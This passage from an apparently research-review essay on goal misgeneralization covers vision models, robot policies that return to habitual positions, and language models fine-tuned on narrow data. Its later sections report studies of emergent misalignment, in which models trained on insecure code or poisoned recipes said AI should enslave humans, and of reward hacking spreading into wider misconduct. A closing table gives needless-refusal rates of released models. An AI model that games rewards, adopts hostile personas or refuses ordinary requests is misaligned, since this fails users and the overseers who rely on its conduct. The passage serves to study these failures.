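The researchers then measured how closely the features of more than two dozen pretrained models fit the additive structure. They used R², the share of the variation in the features explained by adding one vector per factor value. A perfect fit scores 1. They first rescaled the features so that a few strong directions could not inflate the score. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different factors were also close to perpendicular, with an average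 similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

To relate structure to accuracy, they trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones, using a version of dSprites with ten added colours, photographs of objects attached to a robot, and computer-rendered animals. On all three datasets, models with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. The pattern held when the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, but the link with R² was weaker on dSprites and the robot photographs when the classifiers saw most of the combinations, because accuracy was then close to the maximum.

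This supports the idea that additive structure helps models recombine factors, but it is a correlation across models. Something else might make a model's features more orderly and its answers more accurate. An R² of about 0.5 leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained, which fits the mixed results for CLIP on rare pairs.

### From toy scores to natural images

The most useful experiment for learning whether toy failures predict anything about deployed systems would score many models on something like dSprites, then check whether the low scorers make more mistakes with unusual combinations in natural photographs. None of these studies does this. Uselis and colleagues (2026) compare each R² with accuracy on the same dataset, so they relate a model's structure on dSprites only to its accuracy on dSprites. They found the same relationship on ImageNet-AO, a set of generated pictures that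 pair adjectives with nouns in unusual ways, but again measured both on the same pictures.

Evidence from neighbouring areas is mixed. *SYNCR* (2026) uses synthetic footage to test whether models can reason across several videos. Average scores on it ranked 17 open-weight models in much the same order as two tasks with real footage did. The rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, or 0.78 and 0.87 after allowing for model size. The researchers caution that general skill at understanding video could explain this agreement. A ranking of whole models also does not show which mistakes a model will make, and the benchmark did not test held-out combinations.

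*KamonBench* (2026) shows that models trained on synthetic images can fail badly on real ones. Its synthetic images are Japanese family crests, which a fixed grammar builds from a limited set of parts. The researchers tested four models on 114 real crests that the grammar could describe. For 111 of these, every part had appeared in the synthetic training data, yet no model described more than one of the 111 correctly. New combinations cannot be the main reason, because the models did much better on synthetic crests with the same descriptions. They failed because real crests look different from synthetic ones. A good score on a toy test is therefore weak evidence of success on real pictures when the model learned only from toy pictures.

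Pretrained models have seen real photographs, so this gap should matter less for them. Their features showed one common pattern in the photographs of objects attached to a robot, identifying colours almost perfectly and shapes less well. But the experimenters controlled every factor in those laboratory pictures, which are very different from the photographs that users upload.

### Pictures that contradict expectations

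Many recent tests use another kind of unusual combination, a familiar object with a feature it never normally has. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) gave 91 well-known birds and mammals one extra leg each and asked models to count the legs. Dogs on the web almost always have four legs, so "count the legs" and "say four if it is a dog" give the same answer for nearly every photograph. These tests are therefore closer to the diagonal grid, and to CoinRun, than to a grid with a single missing cell.

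*ReactBench* (2026) uses a related design, removing an object from a picture where it would normally appear and asking whether it is there. A model that relies on which objects usually appear together will wrongly answer "yes". LLaVA showed a similar tendency in Qu and Xie's experiments. When the correct answer was "yes", it was more likely to give that answer if the words in the question often occurred together in CLIP's training captions.

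Such tests are hard to write with AI. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) used a language model to invent counter-intuitive scenes. When told to pick two categories at random, the language model kept repeating the same ones. Unusual pictures made this way may cover a narrow range of combinations.

Other tests use combinations of ordinary objects. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on a full description with its accuracy on the separate parts. On one set of its harder questions, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 41% on the parts and 29% on the whole. A Qwen3 model scored 45% and 33%. But CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on such descriptions, scored 38% on the parts and 50% on the whole. As with the pasted objects, targeted training changed the result, but it is not yet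 clear how far the change carries over to other tests.

The strongest commercial models also make such mistakes. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi et al., 2026) tested whether models can combine evidence from video, sound, images and text, and notice when these contradict each other. People scored 88.64%, and the best model tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 73.17%. Most errors came from relying on one source and ignoring the others. The test does not pair objects with attributes, so it is only indirect evidence about combinations of visual factors. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using pictures of counter-intuitive actions. It reports that open-source models often answered from familiar language patterns instead of the picture, even when they reasoned step by step.

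*Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) investigates where such mistakes come from in Gemma 4 and Qwen models. It altered features such as an object's colour, size or number of parts, then reconstructed pictures from the models' internal representations. The pictures preserved the altered features, at least roughly. Yet the unmodified models scored only 8.2% on a strict measure that requires exact matches across pairs of answers. Adjusting their internal activity, without any new instruction, raised this to 17.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 35.9%.

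The models therefore had the information but mostly did not base their answers on it, much like the ResNets trained on a moderate share of combinations and the maze network that tracked the cheese but went to the corner. Broad pretraining let the large vision models detect the altered feature, but it also gave them a strong expectation that usually produced the right answer in training. When the two conflicted, the models often answered according to the expectation. Fine-tuning made them rely on the picture more often, but most of their answers were still wrong on this measure.

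## Whether pretrained robot policies learn habitual positions in place of the instructed task

The vision models often detected an unusual feature but still gave their habitual answer. Robot policies allow a similar test for goals, because where an arm goes when it fails a task is evidence of the goal the policy was pursuing.

Most current robot policies are vision-language-action models. Developers take a pretrained vision-language model, add a component that outputs movements, and train the combined model to predict the movements in recorded demonstrations. If the salad dressing is in the same place in every demonstration, "reach for the salad dressing" and "reach for that place" predict the same movements. The CoinRun levels have the same ambiguity, but the robot also receives an instruction that names the object, and it has learned what the words mean from pretraining.

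### Datasets made of separate fragments

The largest open collection of robot demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million recordings made separately by different groups. Xing and colleagues compared 27 of its component datasets. The images in each varied far less than those in ordinary image datasets, and images from different components hardly overlapped. A background or camera angle therefore reveals which component a recording came from, and with it the likely task. In a simulator, three policies trained on this collection were instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component. All three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another.

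Xing and colleagues measure how closely a relevant factor *u*, such as the object's position, goes with an irrelevant one *v*, such as the camera viewpoint. Their measure is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no positions or viewpoints in common, it equals

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of positions and viewpoints within the two datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1, which is a two-by-two diagonal. With four equally common positions and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. The viewpoint still reveals the dataset, but it is a much poorer guide to the exact position.

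Their simulated experiments agreed with the formula. They trained three policies on two datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. When the viewpoints varied little, the policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Varying the viewpoints more within each dataset, or narrowing the gap between the two ranges, reduced this reliance in all three policies, including the pretrained π0. But variety helped only if it was independent of the task. When they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave every task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new pairings fell to zero.

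In a real-arm experiment, π0 was fine-tuned on data that paired each of two viewpoints with only one of two instructions. When the arm was then asked for the second object from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. The table shows how two kinds of extra data changed this behavior. People scored how strongly the arm followed the viewpoint, and lower scores are better.

| Fine-tuning data | Reliance on the viewpoint | Success on swapped pairings |
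|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The arm smoothly carried out the wrong instruction, so it had kept its skill but was following a proxy goal. Adding a third object to both datasets fixed this by connecting them, even though it supplied neither of the missing pairings. Editing the images so that objects appeared in each other's scenes also helped, lowering the score on the real arm from 0.8 to about 0.25 in a separate test.

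### Moving the object and changing the request

Much of the evidence on newer policies comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. Its standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes to the starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes. Three policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time failed almost completely when objects were moved or the task changed, except that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects. The other two policies succeeded 0% of the time on that group.

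The arms seemed to repeat habitual movements. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies after swapping the requested object with another one, so that the wrong object stood in the requested object's old place. An arm that freezes and an arm that reaches for the old place both have a success rate of zero, so the researchers recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

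The researchers then kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three policies still went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π family, mostly went to where the requested object had been in its own training scenes. Researchers can't determine from a test that only moves the object whether a policy has learned to repeat the scene's original task or to go to the object's usual position.

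Neither habit simply replays a recorded movement. When objects were moved less than 20 cm, π0 reached 42.5% of them and its variant π0-FAST reached 80%, but beyond 30 cm they reached 0% and 3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instruction selects a familiar destination, while visual feedback at close range adjusts the last part of the movement. Grasping at empty air is least like pursuing a goal and closer to the kind of fixed rule that Langosco and colleagues call a device.

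Wrong goals are clearest when the original task is still possible. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes and counted how often the policies completed the instructed task and how often they completed the scene's original task.

| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
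| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These scores fit goal misgeneralization. The policies' skills are intact, since completing the old task requires finding an object, grasping it and putting it in the right place.

Fang and colleagues also tested the policies on the original tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available policy, still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%, because the scene alone usually revealed the task. On a group of ten tasks that share a scene, both policies succeeded only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from choosing among the ten at random. They had learned to use the instruction where the training data required it. *LangForce* (2026) found the same weakness in another benchmark's training data, where a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for one trained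 with them.

When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene, average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of the new tasks they had failed when the old target was present. The remaining 60% failure rate may reflect missing skill, other distractions or both.

### Seeing the object without reaching for it

In CoinRun, it was unclear whether the agent detected the moved coin. Zhang and colleagues came closer to an answer for robots by examining attention, which determines how much each part of a network's input draws on the others. In the vision-language model from which the π policies descend, an object's name draws mainly on the part of the image where the object currently is. After the object moved, this was still true in π0.5 but not in π0. The two policies already differed in this way before either was trained on LIBERO.

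Attention alone doesn't show that a policy uses the information. The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. On the first, the image representation takes in the object's name, and the movement component then reads the image. On the second, the movement component reads the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn, counting only reaches that could not be a habit left over from another task, which lowered the starting figure from 42 to 29 of 200:

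- With the route through the image blocked, the arm reached the moved object 0 times.
- With the direct route blocked, it reached the object 64 times.
- With the direct route blocked and the objects in their original places, it reached them 199 times out of 200.

So π0.5 locates the object and already uses its location to guide the arm, but the direct route usually sends the arm to the object's old position. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same place, so training gave the policy no reason to favour either. π0 never reached for the moved object under either block.

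Zhang and colleagues then used the same measurements to correct the policy while it ran. Let *v* be the movement signal that the policy computes, *v_g* the part that disappears when the main camera's image can't take in the object's name, and *v_d* the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. They replaced *v* with

ṽ = v + 5 v_g − v_d,

which strengthens the first influence and cancels the second. On one group of tasks with moved objects, the arm reached the right object 52.6% of the time instead of 22.0%, and success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. For the milk, reaches went from 0 to 46 out of 50. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

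The correction involved no further training and no information about where the objects were, so the policy must already have been able to do these tasks, as Shah and colleagues require for a wrong goal. A wrong goal doesn't explain every failure, though. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the policy linked the name no more strongly to the sauce than to other objects, and no correction helped, which points to a failure of perception. When objects had moved more than 30 cm, the corrected arm reached half of them but completed only 13% of the tasks, so the policy also lacked skill.

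### New pairings of familiar skills

An instruction can also combine familiar steps in a new way, which *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested with four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. The demonstrations showed only matching pairs, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate, so they fit "put the cube on the named plate" and "put the cube on the plate of its own colour" equally well. After ordinary fine-tuning, three pretrained policies had success rates of 99 to 100% on the matching pairs and 1 to 8% on the twelve others. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with matching pairs and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one failure, it picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

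This is the most direct test of whether pretraining protects a policy from confounded fine-tuning, and here pretraining gave little protection. The policies received an explicit instruction and had learned colour words in pretraining, but they mostly followed the pairing in their demonstrations.

Yang and colleagues also examined publicly released policies that others had fine-tuned on LIBERO. They tested these policies on five tasks, each a new pairing of a familiar object and place, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove, and recorded what the arm did.

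| Policy | Instructed task | A task from training | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.9% | 58.9% | 38.1% |
| π0-FAST | 19.5% | 46.8% | 33.7% |
| π0.5 | 50.9% | 41.2% | 7.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.0% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

The middle column shows proxy-goal failures. The familiar task the arm did instead of the requested one almost always shared either the object or the destination with the instruction. The last column includes cases where the arm failed even to grasp the object, which is closer to a lost skill. About five in six of π0.5's failures were proxy-goal failures.

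Their remedy, CRAFT, changes the instruction attached to a recorded picture so that it names a new pairing. No demonstration of that pairing exists, so the method trains the policy's response to the altered instruction on an existing demonstration of the step required next, such as placing something on the green plate. Success on new pairings rose to between 64% and 84% in simulation, and to 43 of 60 on the real arm. The method assumes that the right movement now does not depend on which object or plate comes later, which the designers had to supply because the policy could not have learned it from the matching pairs alone.

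In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot arm without robot pretraining. Each of the 64 tasks was to put one of four objects into one of four containers and press one of four buttons. A policy trained on only four tasks, with each object, container and button appearing once, had a 0.4% success rate on the others. Fine-tuning it on one demonstration of each task raised the rate to 54.7%, while a new policy trained on the same demonstrations did much worse. The first policy had evidently learned to grasp, place and press, but not which words should call for which action, which seems to account for much of its failure.

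Wang and colleagues also found that policies don't need to train on all 64 tasks. Sixteen are enough to include every pair of values once. For example, with everything numbered from 0 to 3, the button can be the remainder after dividing object plus container by 4. Policies trained on such a set succeeded on 78.2% of the 48 new tasks, while policies trained on all 64 averaged 78.6%. The policies trained on 16 tasks had therefore learned to recombine familiar objects, places and skills.

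Training must cover more combinations when steps depend on one another. In a second task, the arm had to put two objects into different containers but was given only the second container's name. The arm made fewer mistakes when training covered more pairings of the first object with the second container. A policy given only the instruction for the current step could not have solved this task reliably, however much data it had.

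### Whether broader data has reduced the effect

π0.5 learned from more varied data than π0 and improved on it clearly but unevenly. It reaches some moved objects that π0 never reaches, and it completed half of the new LIBERO pairings, where π0 completed 3%. But a more capable policy can also be more reliable at the wrong task. In tests by Fang and colleagues, π0.5 completed the old task more often than π0 did, 60.9% against 45.0%, and it also did better without any instruction.

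Reported progress depends heavily on the benchmark. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting, wording and object layout, and under these changes OpenVLA scored 15.6% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% on the same benchmark for a newer kind of policy, 2.1 points above π0.5, but noted that its method doesn't by itself solve large rearrangements or changes of viewpoint. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus are much milder than those in LIBERO-PRO. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 72.6% of the time under LIBERO-Plus's layout changes and 9.4% under LIBERO-PRO's. Humanoid robots also struggle with new tasks. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), the best policy on unseen tasks scored 25.2%, against 80.2% on tasks from training.

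The strongest evidence that broad training data helps comes from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model of the same name on data from many robots, videos of people, web data and failed attempts. Each recording had detailed labels, such as the current step, the speed and the quality of the work. Some tests asked the robots to reverse habits from the training data, where they had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and had moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. π0.7 followed the reversed instructions much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It managed to return food to the fridge only with the help of a second model that generated a picture of the desired result.

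π0.7 also recombines skills. It folded shirts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had no laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time, about as often as expert operators trying that robot for the first time (80.6%). To find out what the breadth of the data contributed, the researchers trained one version without the most varied fifth of the robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data.

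Success rates were still lower on new tasks (roughly 60 to 80%) than on familiar ones (more than 90%). Ai and colleagues also say they can't be certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a web page accompanying the paper, the company searched extensively for the source of the robot's ability to use an air fryer. It found two recordings of a robot closing one and some related data from an open dataset. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and then did part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

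These results are also hard to compare with the LIBERO tests because Ai and colleagues used π0.7 without fine-tuning it for particular tasks, whereas the policies that returned to old positions had all been fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations after broad pretraining. The experiments with matching cubes and plates suggest that such fine-tuning can restore the ambiguity. A policy with broader pretraining could acquire the same habits if its owners adapted it to a new workplace with demonstrations that always put the same object in the same place.

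## Whether language models learn unintended goals from narrow training

After narrow demonstrations that always paired the blue cube with the blue plate, robot policies still put the cube on that plate, even though they had learned colour words in pretraining. Language models are trained in a similar sequence, first on a large part of the web and then on a much smaller set of tasks, a stage known as post-training. If broad pretraining prevents proxy goals, it should do so in language models, which have the broadest pretraining.

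Most unintended behaviours of language models are not cases of goal misgeneralization. To tell which ones are, it helps to check whether the training feedback was correct, whether the intended goal and the proxy led to the same behaviour throughout training, and whether the model kept its skill in the new situation.

### Choosing among behaviours the model already has

A pretrained model can behave in many ways, so later training may mainly change which behaviour it shows. Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of behaviours. With two of them, the formula is

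π_w(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x).

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Each behaviour, π₁ or π₂, is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and give the share of the time the model follows each policy.

Suppose that reinforcement learning can change only the weights. Barzdukas and colleagues give each policy a score, ηᵢ, and make its weight proportional to e^ηᵢ. If training follows the steepest increase in average reward, each score changes at the rate

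dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and R̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn more than the average gain weight, and the others lose it. How a policy behaves on tasks outside training does not enter the formula at all.

To test this on a real network, the researchers took 375 multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so it is clear which policy the model is following. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's answers, the model answered as each about half the time.

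The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers.

| | Before | After training on label A |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of answers given as Alice** | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| **Accuracy under label A** | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| **Accuracy under label B** | 0.40 | 0 |

The formula explains the direction of these changes. If Alice gets 60% of the questions right under label A and Bob always refuses, the equal mixture earns 0.3 on average. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. Accuracy should therefore rise from 0.30 to 0.60 as the mixture shifts to Alice. The researchers found this in preliminary tests that sampled answers in proportion to their probability. The tests reported in the table always took the most probable answer, which magnified small imbalances in the starting mixture.

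This experiment passes all three checks. The reward went only to correct answers. "Answer every question" and "answer only under label A" earned the same reward in training. The model also kept the skill, since the questions under the two labels were identical and its final accuracy under label A was close to the 65.1% it scored before any of this training. When the researchers trained on label B instead, Bob took over and the model refused everything under label A.

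The same thing happened with larger models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and when the two sets of tasks were reading comprehension and science questions. In a version with six labels and twenty policies, each policy answered under three labels. Training on labels A, D and F led the model to follow the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

In another version, the labels were the years 2024 to 2027, and each policy refused questions dated after its cutoff, which was 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 cutoff dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 cutoff dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Some researchers propose regular retraining on recent tasks as a safeguard, but in this case the model would always fail on the next year's questions.

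Barzdukas and colleagues say that the setup is artificial because the labels are explicit and the policies are easy to identify. They also had trouble making several parts of the experiment more realistic at once. Another limitation is that none of the mixtures contained the policy a developer would want, one that answers under every label, so reinforcement learning could only choose among policies that failed under at least one.

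The mixture of policies in a real pretrained model probably already includes the intended behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, training widens the lead of whichever of the two starts with more weight. Broad pretraining therefore helps if it gives the intended behaviour more initial weight than the proxy, but if the proxy starts ahead, training widens its lead. The result applies to a simplified model with fixed policies, so it is only a guide to what a full network does.

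### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Barzdukas and colleagues planted the unwanted policies themselves. In a better-known experiment, the fine-tuning data did not contain the unwanted behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the reply was only code with a security flaw, without any warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of this kind.

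The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers and rated 20% of them misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered illegal advice or praised Nazi ideas. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

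Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three controls. One had trained on secure code, and one had trained to comply with harmful requests. The third had trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The third control matters most, because only the requests in its training examples differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent implied by the replies in its training data, as well as from their content.

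As in the diagonal grid, "write flawed code" and "harm the user" fit the original examples equally well. A request for flawed code separates the two, because writing it then harms no one. Despite this ambiguity, the case is a poor example of goal misgeneralization. If the aim was a good assistant, it fails the first check, since every training reply was bad for the user. It could pass only if someone had wanted a model that writes flawed code and is otherwise unchanged. Betley and colleagues note that companies do sometimes fine-tune models for such narrow purposes, for example to test security. Even then, the misbehaviour serves no clear goal. They describe it as diffuse and treat it as a different phenomenon from goal misgeneralization.

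The experiment still gives evidence about pretraining. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable successor to GPT-4o. It also appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had been pretrained but not post-trained, so the safety training that developers add later cannot be its only cause. Betley and colleagues also cite research that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model and found that narrow training on bad examples strengthened it. If that is the mechanism, the model learned in pretraining how a malicious character behaves, and fine-tuning made it act like one more often. This resembles the reweighting in the mixture experiments, although there the researchers had built the characters in.

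### Misbehaviour that depends on the context

GPT-4o also gave more misaligned answers when questions resembled its training data. Betley and colleagues saw this effect when they asked it to reply in the form of Python code. In a second dataset, the model continued number sequences, and the training answers often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the researchers worded their questions like the training prompts.

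Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking, in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

| | Fish or the sea | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
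| **Recipes** | poisonous in training | harmless in training |
| **Other questions** | new: 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% misaligned on three questions | new: 0% misaligned |

The fine-tuning data did not include the cases in the bottom row, where the model's behavior depended only on the subject of the question. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave some when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rates are low, and the training data was deliberately bad, so the case fails the first check. It still matters for testing, because an evaluation with no questions about the sea would have missed the problem.

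Mixing good data into the training set, a common remedy for emergent misalignment, limited the bad behaviour to contexts that resembled the bad data in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. An earlier study by other researchers had found that insecure code causes emergent misalignment only if it makes up at least 75% of the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When told to put its answers in a code template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

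Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, the share of misaligned responses under the code template fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the template.

Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the control in which users asked for flawed code for a good reason. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data looked safe on the standard questions, as before. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a similar educational request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned on average, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. The original control therefore still shows that context changes what a model learns, but not that a good reason in the prompt prevents misalignment.

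A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This is meant to make the model link the behaviour to the instruction. In one test, 90 training examples gave answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the format of those examples. When the training prompts included "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers.

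With that instruction back in the prompt, however, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also high with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models had apparently tied the behaviour to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning. A different inoculation prompt gave much better results, so Dubiński and colleagues treat this as one possible outcome and not a general rule.

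### A wrong generalization from correct examples

All of these fine-tuning sets contained bad answers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on sets of about 1,000 examples whose answers were appropriate in context. Some answers recommended selecting animals by sex for breeding, some recommended keeping and sharing research data, and some stated facts about dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs. They then asked the models questions about people for which the same kind of answer would be harmful.

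| Training answers | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts described as facts | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

This is one of the clearest laboratory results on language models to pass all three checks. The researchers used a judge model to screen the training answers and removed the few it rated as misaligned. The rules "recommend keeping the data" and "recommend keeping the data when nobody's privacy is at stake" led to the same answers throughout training. When the prompt included a few good answers to similar questions, misalignment almost disappeared, except in one model on questions about equality. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, the models were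 therefore still capable of the intended behaviour.

Two things limit the result. An AI model wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which makes confusion more likely. "Recommend keeping data" is also closer to a habit than to a goal that a model pursues through several steps. But a milder form of the problem arose with an existing dataset. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers, that involved choosing among options for a harmless reason, such as avoiding certain vehicles to prevent a flat tyre. Training on them produced more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than training on 391 random examples from Dolly.

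Unlike emergent misalignment, the effect did not spread to unrelated subjects. This makes it easy to miss, because standard safety tests showed little change. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 examples of good answers about privacy reduced the privacy problem to its original level. Those 50 made up about 5% of the mixture, similar to the few per cent of levels with a moved coin that redirected the CoinRun agents. In both cases, the developer has to know which combination is missing.

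Bakman and colleagues traced the effect to how the models represent questions internally. Before fine-tuning, the models represented the training and test questions very similarly, so an update that changed the response to one also changed the response to the other. When the researchers made the two representations less alike during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most settings, and the models still learned much of the training data. The representations came from pretraining, which had taught the models enough to tell breeding from hiring but had also led them to represent similarly worded questions in similar ways.

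### Learning from rewarded cheating

Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole, for example by writing code that makes a test report success without solving the problem. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their setup was close to the reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to exploit loopholes in this training also became misaligned in other ways.

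The first fault here is misspecification, so the case fails the first check. Training rewarded cheating, which the designers did not want. A generalization problem then followed, because the reward for cheating on coding tasks did not require misconduct elsewhere. Correcting the reward would have prevented both faults, but a company that misses one loophole cannot tell from the reward alone how far the consequences will spread.

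Inoculation prompting helps to separate the two faults. Telling the model during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the reward still favoured cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the instruction breaks this association. If so, broad pretraining helped to cause the problem, because a network that had never read about dishonest people would not have learned to connect a faked test result with deception in general.

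Standard safety training did not fully remove the effect. After the company trained the models on chat-like prompts with human feedback, they behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where they acted as agents. The safety training covered chat tasks but not agent tasks, a difference similar to the one between the sea and other subjects in the fish experiment.

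Anthropic has started using inoculation prompting to train Claude, so the conditional failures that Dubiński and colleagues found matter in practice. They tested supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and describe their experiments as a toy setting. The failures became milder as the experiments moved closer to Anthropic's method. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on written reasoning was also associated with a lower rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.1% compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

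### Accidental patterns in released models

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the training data. Ordinary post-training data can contain similar patterns by accident, because developers assemble it from many separate datasets. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of such patterns in models that companies had released in late 2025. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

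They built a search program that generates prompts, scores the replies for a chosen fault, and produces more prompts with features of the worst ones. The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 prompts that produced a clear fault.

| Model | Needless contradiction | Needless refusal | Needless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 15 |
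| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 4 |
| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 | 47 |

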